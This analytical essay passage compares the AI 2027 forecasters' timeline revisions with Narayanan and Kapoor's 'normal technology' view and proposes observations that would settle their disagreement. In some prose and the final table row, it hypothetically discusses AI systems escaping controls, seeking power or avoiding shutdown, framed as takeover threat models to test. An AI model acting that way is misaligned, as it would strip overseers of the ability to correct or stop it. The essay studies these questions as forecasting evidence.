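In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo also checked their AI 2027 scenario against events and found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace (*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, 2026). By August the estimate had risen to between 70% and 90%, according to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Their biggest error was overestimating public attention to AI. They had also expected China to merge its AI projects by mid-2026, which it had not done.

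Narayanan and Kapoor see a similar pattern in an essay about 2026 that Kokotajlo wrote in 2021. In the guide on AI as Normal Technology, they called its technical predictions "eerily accurate" but said it mostly got the direction of social change wrong, which Kokotajlo has conceded. The essay's mixed record supports their claim that AI's capabilities are easier to predict than its effects on people. It also gives some reason to take Kokotajlo's capability forecasts seriously.

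The August forecast of when AI could take over coding relied mainly on how much AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo estimated that AI had made programmers at leading companies twice as fast, and that the gain over normal speed was doubling every five months. He thought AI could do all the coding once it made them about 20 times as fast. The gain would then have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes

log₂ 19 ≈ 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months.

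That gives a date in spring 2028. If the gain doubled every three and a half months, as surveys of Anthropic's staff implied, it would be late 2027. But people judge such gains badly. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2025 METR experiment in which experienced programmers believed AI had made them 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower.

The largest revision came on 10 November. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used METR's assessment to calculate that AI was making Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast. Three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of that happening by November. They concluded that their model was wrong, moved their forecast dates earlier and called for an industry-wide pause.

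If a measurement was very unlikely under a model, the measurement may be wrong as well as the model. In August, AI's contribution to research was among the areas furthest behind the *AI 2027* scenario. By November, Lifland and colleagues estimated that it was five months ahead. AI may have improved that quickly, but such a large change in three months could also mean that nobody can measure the contribution well. They also tried several simpler calculations, which mostly gave dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028. These calculations are less independent than they appear, because most of them rely on data from Anthropic.

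Narayanan and Kapoor have changed their minds less, but their emphasis has shifted. In September 2025 they wrote that the AI community was "nowhere close" to recursive self-improvement. In July 2026 Narayanan described it as achievable in the laboratory and asked his audience to suppose that it arrived within a year. He still denied that it would lead automatically to superintelligence or put people out of work. He now defends the normal technology framework as correct "unless and until" some break with the past, which recursive self-improvement might cause. This condition is reasonable, but it means the framework cannot be used to predict whether the break will come.

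### What would count against each view

Narayanan and Kapoor's advice that a breakthrough should not make readers more sceptical of their view is partly right. Evidence favours one view over another only if it is more likely under that view:

new odds = old odds × P(evidence | view A) / P(evidence | view B).

Both views predict that AI will keep improving, so the likelihood ratio for an ordinary new model is close to 1 and the odds between them barely change.

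The advice does not work for every breakthrough, because Narayanan and Kapoor also accept that strong AGI within a decade would mean their framework had failed. If a discovery raised someone's estimate of the chance of such AGI from 10% to 30%, their estimate of the chance that the framework will fail would also have to be at least 30%. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that nobody can develop strong AGI in a laboratory, because it needs long experience of the real world. But that is a claim about capability, and an AI that learned an unfamiliar job from a few days' experience would be strong evidence against it.

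Their case also rests on two largely separate claims. One is that AI will transform the economy slowly, and the other is that people can control AI without solving alignment, which they say "doesn't even seem particularly hard". Evidence against one can leave the other intact. If an AI repeatedly escaped good controls, that would weaken the claim about control even if hospitals and factories still took decades to adopt AI.

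Narayanan and Kapoor call their view "as much a prescription as a prediction", which also makes it difficult to test. If governments gave AI too much power and lost control, the two authors could fairly say that they had advised against it. But events could still show whether people can keep control when they try.

Their clearest concession is in a footnote to the September 2025 guide, where they say their whole thesis might be wrong and that this is "more likely" if someone achieves recursive self-improvement. Elsewhere in the guide they add that if they are wrong, they will probably be "wrong wholesale". The concession depends on what counts as recursive self-improvement. If an automated search for better settings counts, readers learn very little from the concession. If AI has to replace the world's entire research community, the evidence may arrive too late to use. A better test would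 be whether progress keeps accelerating after AI has taken over nearly all the research at one company.

Proponents of the superintelligence view more readily name results that would count against their dates than results that would refute the view. If no AI can replace a leading company's researchers by the end of 2028, the November forecast will look badly wrong. However, the forecasters now assume that nobody deliberately slows development. That condition is fair, since they are campaigning for a slowdown, but they would need to say in advance how large a slowdown would excuse a missed date.

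A missed forecast date would not show that superintelligence is impossible or that people could control it. But the concerned forecasters in Rosenberg's project said they would be less worried if, by 2030, evaluators had found no dangerous abilities such as avoiding shutdown. MIRI offers less to test, since it gives no year and treats good behaviour by today's systems as weak evidence.

Economic growth is a poor test for now, because weak productivity figures are consistent with both views. It would become informative once AI had automated AI research, because the two views predict very different growth after that point.

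Reliability is a better near-term test. In July, Narayanan said that, for now, an AI agent can be only two of three things: general-purpose, unsupervised and used for high-stakes work. In November 2025, the *AI 2027* authors thought developers would plausibly fix this unreliability within five years and probably within ten, while Narayanan and Kapoor expected it to take much longer.

The table turns these disagreements into observations. The thresholds are illustrative, and neither camp has committed itself to them.

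| Possible observation | What the *AI 2027* authors' view predicts | What the normal technology view predicts | Who would have to update |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI chooses research questions and answers them without people, and independent experts accept most of the results | Likely within a few years | Unlikely soon in fields where results are hard to check | Narayanan and Kapoor if it happens by 2028; the *AI 2027* authors if it has not happened by 2031 |
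| AI does nearly all the research at a leading AI company | Progress keeps accelerating | Limits outside the company hold progress back | Narayanan and Kapoor if each year brings more progress than the last; the *AI 2027* authors if the pace soon levels off |
| A general-purpose AI does high-stakes work unsupervised, such as running a power grid, and makes fewer serious errors than experts | Plausible by 2030 and probable by 2035 | Much later | Narayanan and Kapoor if it is common by 2030; the *AI 2027* authors if it is still rare in 2035 |
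| World output grows by about 19% a year, which would double it in four years | Likely soon after strong AGI | Very unlikely for decades | Narayanan and Kapoor if it happens; the *AI 2027* authors if growth is still ordinary several years after strong AGI |
| People using AI compete with the same AI working alone | People soon add little in most fields | People keep adding a lot in most fields | Narayanan and Kapoor if people stop helping even in work that is hard to check; the *AI 2027* authors if people still help long after AI matches experts |
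| An AI tries to gain power or avoid shutdown outside a staged test | Increasingly likely, and eventually too clever for ordinary controls | Possible, but ordinary controls contain it | Narayanan and Kapoor if good controls repeatedly fail; people who fear a takeover if much more capable systems show no such behaviour even when they could succeed |
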